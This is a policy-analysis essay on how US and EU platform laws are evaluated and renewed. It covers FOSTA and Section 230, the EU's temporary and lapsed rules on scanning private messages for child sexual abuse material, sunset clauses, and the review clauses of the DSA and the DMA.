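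Evidence on sex workers' safety comes mostly from surveys. The economist Manisha Shah (2026), in *The illegal market for sex in the United States*, cites a survey of 98 sex workers. After Backpage closed, 73 per cent of them felt less economically stable and about a third reported more violence from clients. The researchers recruited them through social media and activist networks, which probably reached many opponents of the law. They also could not separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the Backpage seizure.

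Majic, Ditmore and Li (2024), in *440 Sex Workers Cannot Be Wrong*, asked a larger group how they used online platforms and what happened when platforms restricted them. Respondents said that FOSTA had exposed them to more violence, partly because it made screening clients online harder. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which supported the survey, had sued to overturn the law, but the respondents' account is plausible because sex workers who lose access to warnings about dangerous clients have less information when deciding whom to meet. However, neither survey was likely to reach people under a trafficker's control, whom Congress meant to help.

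### The case for the law

Senator John McCain, a co-sponsor, called it "disgraceful" that Section 230 had protected Backpage from liability. The New Republic replied that this was untrue, since prosecutors had not needed FOSTA to act against Backpage. Both had a point, because Section 230 did not stop the federal government from prosecuting the site but had stopped victims from suing it.

Victims' advocates relied on the second point. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children told The Ringer (2018) that survivors should be able to hold everyone who played a part in their abuse accountable, including websites. A successful prosecution does not give a victim that choice. The advocates also had reason to focus on websites. GAO reports that in 84 per cent of active federal trafficking cases in 2019 for which the method was known, defendants had found buyers mainly online. A Senate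 investigation had found that Backpage deleted words such as "lolita" and "amber alert" from ads before publishing them, which hid signs that the person for sale was a child.

Justice Department officials saw some use for the new crime because it carries a longer maximum sentence than most of the alternatives, and because charging it alongside another crime gives prosecutors a second chance of a conviction. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director responsible for the report, told Filter for its article *Federal Watchdog* that it "may be premature" to dismiss the law after three years.

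### Why the law stayed as it was

FOSTA has no expiry date, so Congress never had to vote to keep it. The law did not require a general review. Section 8 required only one GAO report, on restitution and damages, and GAO added an account of enforcement. Nobody had to find out whether trafficking had fallen or what had happened to sex workers, and Congress did not have to respond to the report.

No official body had the job of proposing changes either. In Germany, the justice ministry both oversaw the evaluation and drafted the amendments, but the US Justice Department had little reason to ask for a better version of a law it seldom used. The law's harm did not depend on prosecutions. Craigslist removed its ads before the law was in force.

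Congress had no time to revise FOSTA before it took effect, as Colorado's legislature did when it replaced its AI Act, because FOSTA applied from the day Trump signed it. After that, any amendment would have required members of Congress to vote to loosen a law against child trafficking, and an opponent could easily have used that vote against them in an election.

Some members of Congress tried to get better evidence first. In December 2019, Warren, Senator Ron Wyden and Representatives Ro Khanna and Barbara Lee introduced a bill for a national study of sex workers' health and safety. Warren was the only one of the four who had voted for FOSTA, according to The Hill's *Democrats introduce bill to study impact of sex trafficking law*. The bill failed, and they tried again in March 2022 and December 2024.

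The last version would have given the health and justice departments a year to report, and required the attorney general to report on trafficking investigations as well. The sponsors introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had almost no chance of passing. They also asked the departments to do the research without waiting for a law.

The courts made the only real change. Woodhull, Koszyk and three other plaintiffs sued in June 2018, arguing that the law's phrase "promote or facilitate" was so broad that it could make safety advice or campaigning a crime. A judge ruled that they had no standing to sue, but the appeals court reversed that decision in 2020. In July 2023 the appeals court upheld the law but ruled that "promote or facilitate" means aiding and abetting prostitution, so the crime does not cover general advocacy, advice that protects sex workers from abuse,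 or archives of old web pages.

The ruling removed much of the vagueness that critics had complained about, but sites had already acted on their own, more cautious reading five years earlier. EFF, a digital rights group that represented the challengers, welcomed the narrower meaning but said that online services still faced uncertainty. The ruling does not require Craigslist to bring back its personal ads. In 2020 the court had thought the site would probably do so if the law was struck down, but the law was upheld.

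### Giving Section 230 an expiry date

Some senators now want to end Section 230 so that Congress must decide what replaces it. In early 2025, Columbia Journalism Review described a plan by the Republican Lindsey Graham and the Democrat Dick Durbin to let the section expire on 1 January 2027 unless technology companies accepted new rules. That December they introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would repeal the section two years after enactment. The bill has ten sponsors, five from each party.

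The sponsors hope that a repeal date would make companies negotiate, because a company that helped block reform would then lose its immunity instead of keeping it. Durbin said in a December 2025 statement that a sunset would "force Big Tech to come to the table", and that if the companies refused, their victims could go to court.

But the deadline would also strengthen anyone who wants to abolish Section 230. A senator with that aim could reject every replacement and wait for the deadline to pass. Congress might also fail to agree in time, a risk that the EU took with its temporary law on scanning private messages. Small forums that had no part in the negotiations would then lose their protection along with Facebook.

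If Congress repealed Section 230, courts would have to fall back on older liability rules. In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts partly because it moderated them, and Congress wrote Section 230 to remove that penalty for moderating. Without it, some sites might stop moderating to avoid the same treatment. Columbia Journalism Review expects that others would moderate much more aggressively or stop hosting users' posts.

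Craigslist reacted to FOSTA by deleting lawful ads within two days, which supports that prediction. The comparison is imperfect because FOSTA threatened website owners with prison, whereas repealing Section 230 would mainly expose companies to civil suits and state law. Repeal would make FOSTA's exceptions to Section 230 pointless, but the federal crime that FOSTA created would remain.

Digital rights groups also oppose the plan for political reasons. Fight for the Future's campaign page *Bad Internet Bills* argues that bills attacking Section 230 would give the Trump administration more power to censor. A government might find it easier to pressure companies that feared lawsuits, but the bill would give officials no new power to order removals.

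Courts have meanwhile been narrowing Section 230 without Congress. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the section is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *section 230*, which collects critical commentary on such cases, argues that the section was valuable mainly because it ended weak lawsuits early. A company that must defend a case for years may settle or delete content even if it would eventually win. If more courts follow the Ninth Circuit, companies will have less protection to lose in a repeal and perhaps less reason to bargain over a replacement.

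The sunset bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *Sunset Section 230 Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026, and Fight for the Future was still asking supporters to lobby against it in late November. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

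## The EU's temporary law on scanning private messages

The sponsors of the American sunset bill hope that an expiry date on Section 230 will force Congress to agree on something better. The EU set itself a similar deadline in 2021, when it passed a temporary law that lets messaging services scan private messages for child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers expected a permanent law to replace it within three years. They have since extended the temporary law, let it lapse and revived it, but they still have not passed a permanent one.

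### Why scanning needed an exemption

Several email and messaging services had checked messages for child sexual abuse material for years, although no EU law required it. Most use hash matching, in which software turns each image into a code, called a hash, and compares it with those of images that specialists have already confirmed as abuse. Some companies also use AI to find abuse images that nobody has catalogued, or to spot signs that an adult is grooming a child. These tools make more mistakes because they have to assess content instead of looking for a match.

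Until December 2020, only the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governed this scanning. It gives companies several possible grounds for processing personal data. The stricter ePrivacy Directive, which forbids monitoring messages without users' consent, began to apply to web email, messaging and internet calls on 21 December 2020, because a 2018 law had widened the EU's definition of a communications service to include them. According to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), the current version of the temporary law, the directive has no specific rule on scanning for child abuse, and not all member states have created their own exception.

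The Commission proposed an exemption on 10 September 2020, about three months before the change, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Commission proposal on the temporary derogation from the e-Privacy Directive*. Lawmakers did not adopt it until July 2021. In the meantime, Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU, while Google and Microsoft continued. US companies must report child sexual abuse material to the American National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Its reports about the EU fell by about 58 per cent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026).

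The exemption, Regulation 2021/1232, suspended two articles of the directive for companies that chose to scan for this purpose. It did not require scanning, and companies still needed a legal basis for it under the GDPR. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *Did the EU Parliament really vote not to protect children online?* (2026) that the law therefore gave "only the illusion of legal certainty". EDRi also says that the German government advised German providers not to scan.

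Lawmakers made the exemption temporary because the Commission was preparing a permanent law, which it proposed in May 2022. The exemption would end on 3 August 2024, or sooner if the permanent law replaced it, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023).

### The extension and the lapse

The permanent proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan messages. Critics said this was incompatible with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, and member states argued over the proposal until late 2025. In April 2024, with no agreement reached, the EU extended the temporary law to 3 April 2026. The Commission had proposed the extension on 30 November 2023, nearly three weeks before it published its first report on how the law was working.

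The next time, the Commission improved the order by reporting before it proposed an extension, but it acted later. It published its second report on 27 November 2025 and on 19 December proposed extending the law by another two years, to 3 April 2028. That left 15 weeks before the law expired for a procedure that, by EDRi's estimate, usually takes at least a year.

On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for an extension of the law to August 2027 with much tighter limits, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. Under Parliament's version, companies could look only for images that experts had already identified, or that a user or a recognised organisation had flagged. They could scan only people whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a link to such material, and could not scan encrypted messages. The lead negotiator, the German Social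 Democrat Birgit Sippel, said that a narrower law would "withstand judicial scrutiny".

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted the Commission's text unchanged. Its negotiators could compromise on the end date but not on what companies could scan, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026). The talks failed on 16 March. A spokesperson for the Council's presidency said most governments thought Parliament's limits would have made the measure ineffective.

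Parliament had already scheduled a final vote for 26 March, expecting to approve a deal. The European People's Party (EPP), the main conservative group, used the vote to try to replace Parliament's text with the Council's, which would have become law at once. The attempt failed, and members then rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to Parliament's announcement, *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exemption expired after 3 April.

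The sunset clause worked as it should, in that supporters of the law had to win a vote to keep it and lost. But the two sides did not reach a compromise. An expiry date leads to one only if both sides fear the lapse more than they dislike each other's terms, and EDRi cites leaked documents suggesting that the Council may have preferred no deal to a narrower law.

### How the law came back

Under the EU treaties, the Council can adopt its own position after Parliament's first vote and send it back for a second reading. The text then becomes law unless Parliament rejects or amends it within a set time, which takes a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. EDRi's *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026) gives the threshold in July as 360 votes, and its figures imply a total of 719 members.

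The Council seldom uses this route after Parliament has rejected a proposal. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, an EPP member, suggested it to the governments, and the Council adopted its position on 2 July. The EPP then used an urgency procedure to skip the responsible committee and bring the text to a vote on 9 July, at the last full session before the summer break. A total of 112 members did not take part in the vote to reject it.

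| Vote in 2026 | For | Against | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March: extend the law with tighter limits | 458 | 103 | More for than against | Passed |
| 26 March: extend the law as the Commission proposed | 228 | 311 | More for than against | Failed, and the law lapsed |
| 9 July: reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | 360 for | Failed |
| 9 July: scan only specific suspects | 322 | 255 | 360 for | Failed |
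| 9 July: no scanning for unknown images | 345 | 237 | 360 for | Failed |
| 9 July: no scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | 360 for | Failed |
| 9 July: reject the text as amended | 276 | 286 | 360 for | Failed, and the text stood |

The law ended in March on 311 votes but returned in July even though 314 members voted to stop it. Staying away in March had no effect on the result, but blocking the law in July took 360 votes, so staying away then in effect supported the Council. Opponents fell 46 votes short, and 129 members abstained or did not vote. The same threshold defeated three amendments that most of those voting supported.

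Only amendments that protect end-to-end encryption reached 360 votes. They seem to have won over some opponents, because the last vote had a small majority against rejection, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. The final text might therefore have survived an ordinary vote. But under ordinary rules, Parliament would have rejected the Council's text earlier that day, before anyone could amend it.

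Most members of Parliament had voted for a narrow extension, but both times the default outcome prevailed instead. In April the old law expired, and in July they got a broader one because the Council's text would pass unless 360 members voted to stop it. EDRi objects that forcing another reading undermined Parliament's democratic process. Metsola's side could answer that the Council is an equal legislator, that most governments wanted the broad version, and that even Parliament had not wanted the law to lapse.

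The new law does not cover messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" also exclude scanning on a user's phone before the message is encrypted. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) describes apps such as WhatsApp and Signal as exempt. This means the law's permission to scan does not extend to them, so the ordinary ban on monitoring still protects their users.

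The Council approved the amended text on 23 July. France called the encryption wording "very broad" in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), but consented to avoid delaying the law. According to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), the Council said it had not committed to using the same wording in the permanent law. The new exemption, Regulation 2026/1881, has applied since 31 July 2026 and will end on 3 April 2028.

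### Four months without the law

Although the law's drafters had not planned it, the lapse let researchers see what happened without the exemption. According to heise online's *Chat control*, a Commission spokesperson said companies could no longer search private messages for abuse material. An industry insider replied that the law had become unclear but that scanning was not necessarily illegal. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced in *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* that they would continue.

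Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) had warned of a drastic fall in reports. After the exemption lapsed, it still received more than 10,000 a month from NCMEC, according to Meister's *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026). The number dropped slightly, but the BKA said that the number often fluctuated and that it could not see a concrete link to the lapse. Meister puts the daily figure at more than 500. In 2024, when the exemption was in force, the average was about 560, based on the annual total in the BKA's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025).

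Reports fell sharply in 2020 but hardly at all in 2026, most likely because Facebook stopped scanning in 2020, while its parent company, Meta, kept scanning in 2026. Meta accounts for nearly all the material that companies report finding under the exemption. In 2024 it reported 1.5 million items from EU users, compared with about 5,800 for Microsoft and 1,824 for Google.

Meister concludes that the law is unnecessary, but the figures support only the claim that a few large companies will keep scanning for some months without it. Those companies were lobbying for its return during that time and might not have accepted the legal risk for years. The German total would barely change if a smaller European service stopped scanning. If the Commission's spokesperson was right about the legal position, the companies were scanning illegally, so their conduct cannot show that an exemption was unnecessary.

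The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds and catalogues images of child abuse. Its *EU Failure on Child Safety* cites the 58 per cent fall in reports in 2020 as a warning of what a lapse does, but gives no comparable figures for 2026. The IWF is right that fewer reports do not mean less abuse, but the number of reports is also a poor measure of how many children the scanning protects.

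### What the evaluations could establish

The 2021 law required companies and member states to supply data, and the Commission to report on the law's accuracy and proportionality. In its first report, *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023), the European Commission described the data as late, incomplete and hard to compare. The 2024 extension led to a standard reporting form, but the Commission adopted it only that November. None of the companies used it for their 2024 data, saying it had come too late. As a result, the Commission's second report (2025), which has the same title, repeats most of the complaints in the first.

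Companies reported low error rates, but they measured different things:

- Google had people check the images that its hash matching flagged. In 2024 they rejected 10 of 1,834, or 0.54 per cent.
- Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, used the same approach for new images and suspected grooming. Its moderators rejected 13 per cent of the cases in 2024 and 20 per cent the year before.
- Meta divided the items it had restored by all the items it had acted on, which gave 0.12 per cent in 2024.
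- Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate.

Meta counts a decision as a mistake only if the user appealed and won. Users appealed against about 76,900 of its 1.5 million decisions in 2024, and Meta reversed about 1,800 of those, or 2.3 per cent. It is unclear how many of the other 1.4 million decisions were right, because some innocent users may not have bothered to appeal or may have been too embarrassed.

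The Commission also wrote that some tools produce as few as one false positive in 50 billion, while the BKA found that nearly half of NCMEC's reports in 2024, about 99,000 of 205,728, were not criminally relevant in Germany. These figures can both be true because they appear to be shares of different things. The Commission's figure makes sense as a share of all the images a tool checks. A tool that accurate would probably have made no false matches among the 9.6 billion items Microsoft scanned worldwide in 2024. The German figure is a share of the reports that reach the police. Some of those reports are for images that matched correctly but are legal in Germany, and others come from less exact tools or from services that the exemption does not cover.

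The reports could not show how much the scanning achieved. The Commission wrote in 2023 that authorities had identified thousands of children and obtained more than 2,000 convictions. But many member states could not separate cases that began with a company's report from those that began with a tip-off or ordinary police work. The companies also did not say whether they had carried out the data protection assessments that the law set as a condition.

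The Commission concluded twice that the data were "insufficient" to judge whether the law was proportionate, meaning whether the benefit to children justified the intrusion on everyone else, but that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". The German government had reasoned similarly about overblocking. In both cases the people reporting had an interest in the result. The Commission had also proposed the extensions and the permanent law, and in its second report it urged Parliament and the Council to adopt the permanent law.

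### Whom to scan

Lawmakers agree that scanning interferes with privacy. The recitals of the 2026 regulation describe it as an interference with the rights of all users, including those whose messages contain nothing illegal. The dispute is about whether finding some offenders justifies automatic checks on everyone.

European Digital Rights (EDRi) says companies should scan only the messages of people reasonably suspected of a serious crime. It also worries about what else large companies do with the messages they read. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) replies that hash matching is not surveillance, because nobody sees a message unless the software flags it. That is a good answer to the fear that company staff will read private conversations, but a weaker answer to the objection about suspicion, because the software still scans the messages of people who are not suspected of anything.

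The IWF has a stronger case against limiting scanning to known images. Lists of known images grow only when someone finds new ones, so companies allowed to look only for listed images will miss a child whose abuse began last month. Generative AI makes this worse, since an offender can produce images that are on no list. But the tools that search for new images and grooming also flag more innocent people, judging by Yubo's figures. Parliament's majority wanted to give up those tools, and the Council wanted to keep them.

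After the talks failed in March, ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child rights organisations, accused policymakers of a "conscious failure" to extend the exemption. More than 240 organisations signed a statement it coordinated. EDRi blamed the Commission for proposing the extension so late and the Council for refusing every safeguard. The dates support its complaint about the Commission, but its complaint about the Council is harder to judge because the Council thought the safeguards would have defeated the law's purpose.

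The permanent law is closer to agreement but not finished. In November 2025 the Council dropped the idea of compulsory scanning orders. According to Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), the Council would instead make voluntary scanning permanent, with a review within three years to consider whether to require it. If that version passes, the EU will make a temporary measure permanent without the evidence that the Commission's reports were supposed to provide.

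Negotiators had hoped to finish on 29 June 2026. By August, according to EDRi, they had agreed to protect encryption and drop rules on age verification. They had not settled whether companies may scan all users voluntarily or must scan only suspects. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) had identified this as the main dispute in June. They scheduled another round for 29 September, and the IWF expected the talks to continue for some months.

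### Do expiry dates prompt evaluation?

The idea of making laws expire automatically, so that legislators have to review them, spread in the United States in the 1970s. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause. Under such laws a state agency, often a board that licensed a profession, closed on a set date unless the legislature voted to keep it. About 35 states had passed similar laws within five or six years. By 1990, when the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the results, about a dozen had repealed or suspended them. The reviews took up much of legislators' and officials' time, the affected agencies and professions lobbied hard, and few important agencies closed.

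Texas kept its law. Since 1977, a commission with its own staff has reviewed most state agencies about every 12 years and proposed changes before the legislature votes. The state has abolished dozens of agencies and rewritten the rules of many others. Other states had the same kind of deadline, but Texas also employed people to prepare for it.

Jacob Gersen, an American law professor, set out the case for temporary laws in a 2007 article, *Temporary Legislation*. A legislature that faces a new risk can act before it understands the problem, then decide again once it knows more. He also pointed out that letting a law expire redistributes power, because everyone who must consent to a renewal gets another chance to bargain.

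The EU case supports Gersen's point about power better than his point about information. Only the Commission can formally propose EU laws, so if the 2021 exemption had been permanent, Parliament could not have reopened it on its own. The expiry date gave Parliament an opportunity, which it used to win the exclusion of encrypted messages. But the members who voted in 2026 knew little more about how well scanning worked than members had in 2021.

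Legislators can keep renewing a surveillance law for years without learning much about it. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombings in Birmingham, and renewed or replaced it for a quarter of a century. In the United States, 16 powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. It repeatedly renewed section 215, which let investigators demand business records, while the National Security Agency secretly used that section to collect the phone records of millions of Americans.

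Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that programme in 2013. In January 2014 an independent oversight board reported that it could not find any case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored it a day later with a ban on bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress did not revive it. The expiry date mattered because it forced a vote when the evidence was available, but the evidence came from the leak and the oversight board.

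Legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás compared temporary laws in several countries in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She thinks legislators should use such laws more, especially where technology changes quickly, but insists that they plan the evaluation when they write the law. She also distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply a rule to a limited group or area for a limited time so that officials can compare the results. The EU's exemption applied across the whole EU at once, and the only comparisons came from the two gaps that lawmakers had failed to prevent.

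On this evidence, an expiry date usually leads to renewal, and it leads to a real evaluation only where somebody has the staff and data to do one before the vote. The 2026 regulation improves the data somewhat by requiring companies to report on a standard form by the end of January 2027 and member states to supply statistics every year. But the Commission's next report is not due until the end of January 2028, 18 months after the law took effect and nine weeks before the exemption expires. In 2025 the Commission published its report 18 weeks before the expiry date, and the negotiators still ran out of time.

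## Scheduled reviews in EU platform law

The EU's exemption for scanning private messages will end in April 2028 unless lawmakers renew it. Most EU platform laws have no end date and instead contain review clauses, which usually assign the review to the Commission. These laws stay in force even if lawmakers fail to agree on changes, but lawmakers also feel little pressure to decide anything.

### The E-Commerce Directive and its missing reports

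The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected hosts from liability for illegal content as long as they removed it quickly once they knew of it. Companies could design their own removal systems. The directive also protected services that only transmit data or store temporary copies to speed up transmission, and it barred governments from making intermediaries monitor everything their users did. The European Commission described these rules in its 2020 evaluation as a balance between encouraging innovation, getting illegal content removed, and protecting free expression and privacy.

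That freedom left gaps, as the directive did not define a valid complaint or require a host to tell users that it had removed their posts. Article 21, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 21 Re-examination* (2000), required the Commission to report before 17 July 2003 and every two years after that. The reports had to consider, among other things, "notice and take down" procedures and the liability of search engines and sites that provide links.

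The Commission's first report on the directive came out on 21 November 2003, four months late. It found that the directive had had a substantial and positive effect on e-commerce, but conceded that experience was limited, according to the European Parliament's *Electronic commerce in the internal market* (2003). The deadline for member states to write the directive into national law had passed only in January 2002. The Commission proposed no revision. Out-Law reported that Frits Bolkestein, the commissioner responsible, said "we cannot sit back" because the sector was changing rapidly.

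Nine reports had fallen due by December 2020, when the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), but it seems to have published only the first. It studied the directive in other ways. According to Galexia, a consultancy, it asked three universities to examine how member states applied the rules. Its staff also published a long working paper in 2012. That year the Commission announced a measure on notice and takedown and held a consultation, but it did not go on to propose the measure. The directive set no penalty for a missed report. Parliament or a member state could have sued the Commission for failing to act, but apparently none did.

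The missing reports matter more because courts could not fix everything the directive lacked. They could interpret a phrase such as "actual knowledge", but they could not set up a complaints system for people whose lawful posts a platform had deleted. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2018) argued that the directive had worked well because its terms were flexible enough for courts to apply to new kinds of business, and saw "no pressing need for a reform". This was partly right, since the EU kept the safe harbour almost unchanged when it rebuilt the rules, as Parliament had asked.

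Lawmakers filled the gaps with other laws. Germany passed the NetzDG. The EU gave copyright its own liability regime in 2019, and in 2021 it required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. CERRE's *The e-commerce Directive as the cornerstone of the Internal Market* (2020), which summarises a study for Parliament, notes that the EU had added many new rules, enforcement tools and institutions over 20 years. The directive's review clause had rightly listed takedown procedures as a subject for review in 2000, but the EU did not adopt general rules on them until 2022.

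### What the Digital Services Act kept and added

The DSA moved the directive's safe harbours and its ban on general monitoring into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It left courts to decide which safe harbour, if any, covers a search engine, so one of the questions in the old review clause is still open.

Most of what the Digital Services Act added concerns procedure. Every host must let people report illegal content electronically and must tell users why it has removed or restricted their posts. Online platforms, except the smallest, must also give users at least six months to appeal a decision, and may not use software alone to decide the appeal. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. These rights also apply when a platform removes a post under its own terms, which the NetzDG did not cover until Germany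 amended it.

The Commission itself supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have further duties. Once a year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact, they must assess how their service could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections or children. They must then reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

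The DSA also replaced the single two-yearly report with a series of reports on different subjects. The text in Prighter's *Article 91 Review* required the Commission to report by 17 November 2025 on the rules for designating the largest platforms and on how the Act fits with other laws. Reports on small firms and on the board of national regulators are due in February 2027. A full evaluation, including the Act's effect on freedom of expression, is due in November 2027 and every five years afterwards. The Commission has to propose amendments only "where appropriate".

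### The November 2025 report

This time the European Commission met its deadline to the day, 21 months after the DSA began to apply in full. Its report, *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), draws on the Commission's own experience, an outside contractor's study and three surveys, with 97 responses in total from civil society groups, national authorities and service providers. Most of the work was legal analysis. The Commission compared the DSA with 54 other EU laws and found that in most cases the DSA and the other law complemented each other.

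It also found some duplication. A platform may have to report the same removals under the DSA and under the terrorist content rules, in different formats and at different times. The DSA exempts small platforms from its duty to protect children, but a small video-sharing site faces similar duties under the EU's audiovisual law. Service providers said that overlapping rules used 15 to 30 per cent of their legal and IT resources. They have an interest in fewer rules, so the true share is probably no higher.

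The Commission concluded that the threshold of 45 million users had met its purpose and was "well calibrated". Its best evidence was how quickly platforms had been designated. Shein, the online clothes seller, opened its European site to other traders in June 2023, reported 108 million users in February 2024 and was designated that April. The shopping app Temu arrived in the EU in April 2023 and was designated about a year later. By late 2025 the Commission had made 25 designations, more than it had forecast, and withdrawn one.

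This shows that the threshold of 45 million EU users catches large services quickly, but not whether it leaves out services that do serious harm, because the Commission's argument concerns only services that crossed it. Telegram reported about 41 million EU users in early 2024, four million below the threshold for the stricter duties. Someone would have to compare services just below the threshold with those just above it to find out whether 45 million is a better figure than 30 million. Platforms also count their own users, though regulators can ask how they do it.

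The DSA contains one automatic adjustment. If the EU's population changes by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level, the Commission must change the threshold to keep it at a tenth of the population. The population had grown by 2.7 million, or about 0.6 per cent, so the Commission left the threshold unchanged. This trigger is precise but tracks the wrong thing, since a platform's risk to its users hardly depends on the size of the EU's population.

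The Commission said it did not intend the report "to reopen or reconsider the DSA". Lawmakers had written the early review into the Act so that they could adapt the threshold if necessary. But the Commission said that, because of generative AI, it might need to revisit its conclusion about which services the Act covers by November 2027. A chatbot that counts as an online platform or search engine would face the strictest duties once it reached 45 million users.

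### The April 2026 review of the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also from 2022, deals with competition. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. By April 2026 there were seven: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. They may not, for instance, favour their own products in search results or combine a person's data across services without consent. Most of these duties began to apply in March 2024. The Commission must review the Act every three years, and the first report was due by 3 May 2026.

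The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) appeared five days early. The Commission used gatekeepers' compliance reports, its own monitoring and about 450 contributions from the public. Of these contributions, 290 were responses to the main questionnaire and 97 to a separate one on AI. An outside contractor studied whether social networks should have to connect with each other, as messaging services already must on request.

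The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that at some gatekeepers more than 45 per cent of users refused to let the company combine their data, and on some consent screens up to 90 per cent refused. This is a direct sign that the duty to ask for consent gave people a choice they wanted. Other evidence is weaker. Smaller browsers reported a rise in users after phones began to show a menu of alternatives, but those companies benefit from the law. More than 40 firms had used the new tools for moving data, which shows that the tools work but gives little indication of how many customers have switched.

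The Commission concluded that the DMA was "fit for purpose" and needed no amendment, though its staff wrote that the factual basis was "too limited" for a legislative revision. This weakens the Commission's conclusion, because such limited evidence also cannot show that the law needs no change. The Commission listed a possible framework for "structured assessment" of the Act's impact among its future tasks, so it carried out the first review without one. The next review is due in 2029.

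The Commission followed the same pattern on AI and cloud computing. Many respondents to the AI questionnaire wanted it to enforce the existing duties strictly, many others wanted a new category for generative AI, and a smaller group that included gatekeepers warned against acting too soon. The Commission added no category and no new duties. It is instead applying the existing duties, for example by specifying how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors, possibly including chatbots. It may also designate some AI services as "virtual assistants", a category that has been in the Act from the start but contains no services.

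The Act also covers cloud computing, but the Commission had not designated any cloud provider when the review appeared. One reason is that a service normally qualifies if it has 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and few individuals are counted because organisations buy cloud services. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, reports that three American companies hold more than 65 per cent of the European cloud market. In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft even though their cloud services fall below these thresholds, and it hoped to finish them within a year. A third investigation is examining whether the Act's duties suit cloud services. Its report is due by May 2027 and could lead to new duties.

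### What critics and gatekeepers wanted

Some critics wanted the Act to react faster. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper only if its service has met the user figures in each of the last three financial years. An AI service that first reached 45 million users in 2024 would meet this test only after the end of 2026. Under the DSA, which also uses the figure of 45 million, the Commission designated Shein ten months after Shein opened its site to other traders. Respondents asked for a shorter period. The Commission replied that it can designate a company after an investigation without waiting for it to meet this test. It added that it can impose a few duties on an emerging gatekeeper, a power it had not used by the time of the review.

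Others wanted the duty to connect with rivals extended to social networks, so that someone who left Instagram could keep in touch with friends there. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, called social media "the next frontier for the DMA". The contractor had found that such connections were possible but harder to build than those between messaging services, and that demand was limited. The Commission postponed a decision. Many respondents also asked for larger fines, binding deadlines for investigations and independent audits of what gatekeepers say they have done.

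Some gatekeepers argued that the EU should abolish the Act or change it substantially. They said that compliance was expensive, that the Act damaged privacy and security, and that its thresholds might have been set to catch companies from certain countries. They wanted fines based only on European revenue and only for deliberate or repeated breaches. Some respondents proposed a formal way to lift outdated duties, which is a reasonable request. The Commission can remove a designation, as it did for Facebook Marketplace in April 2025, but a duty that is no longer useful stays in force for every company still designated.

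### Can the enforcer judge its own law?

The Commission proposed the DMA, enforces it alone, evaluated it and is the only body that can propose amendments, so it has reasons to find that the law works. It also has a reason to avoid amendments, because once it proposes one, Parliament and member states can rewrite other parts of the Act, and gatekeepers and foreign governments will lobby them to do so.

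The Commission acknowledged that the Act had not reached its full potential, that many small businesses did not know their new rights and that four investigations into non-compliance were still open. It was less open about causes within its own control. Kirkwood mentions rumours that the Commission had held back enforcement because of trade talks with the United States. If they were true, the Commission would be the body least likely to report it. Aline Blankertz of Rebalance Now, a group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power, objected that the review did not mention American pressure.

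Outside opinion can be biased too. About 27 per cent of those who answered the main DMA questionnaire, and 35 per cent of those who answered the one on AI, declared a link with a gatekeeper. Often they only sold an app or bought advertising through one, so these shares overstate how many respondents the gatekeepers influenced. But a small developer who depends on Apple's app store may still hesitate to criticise Apple.

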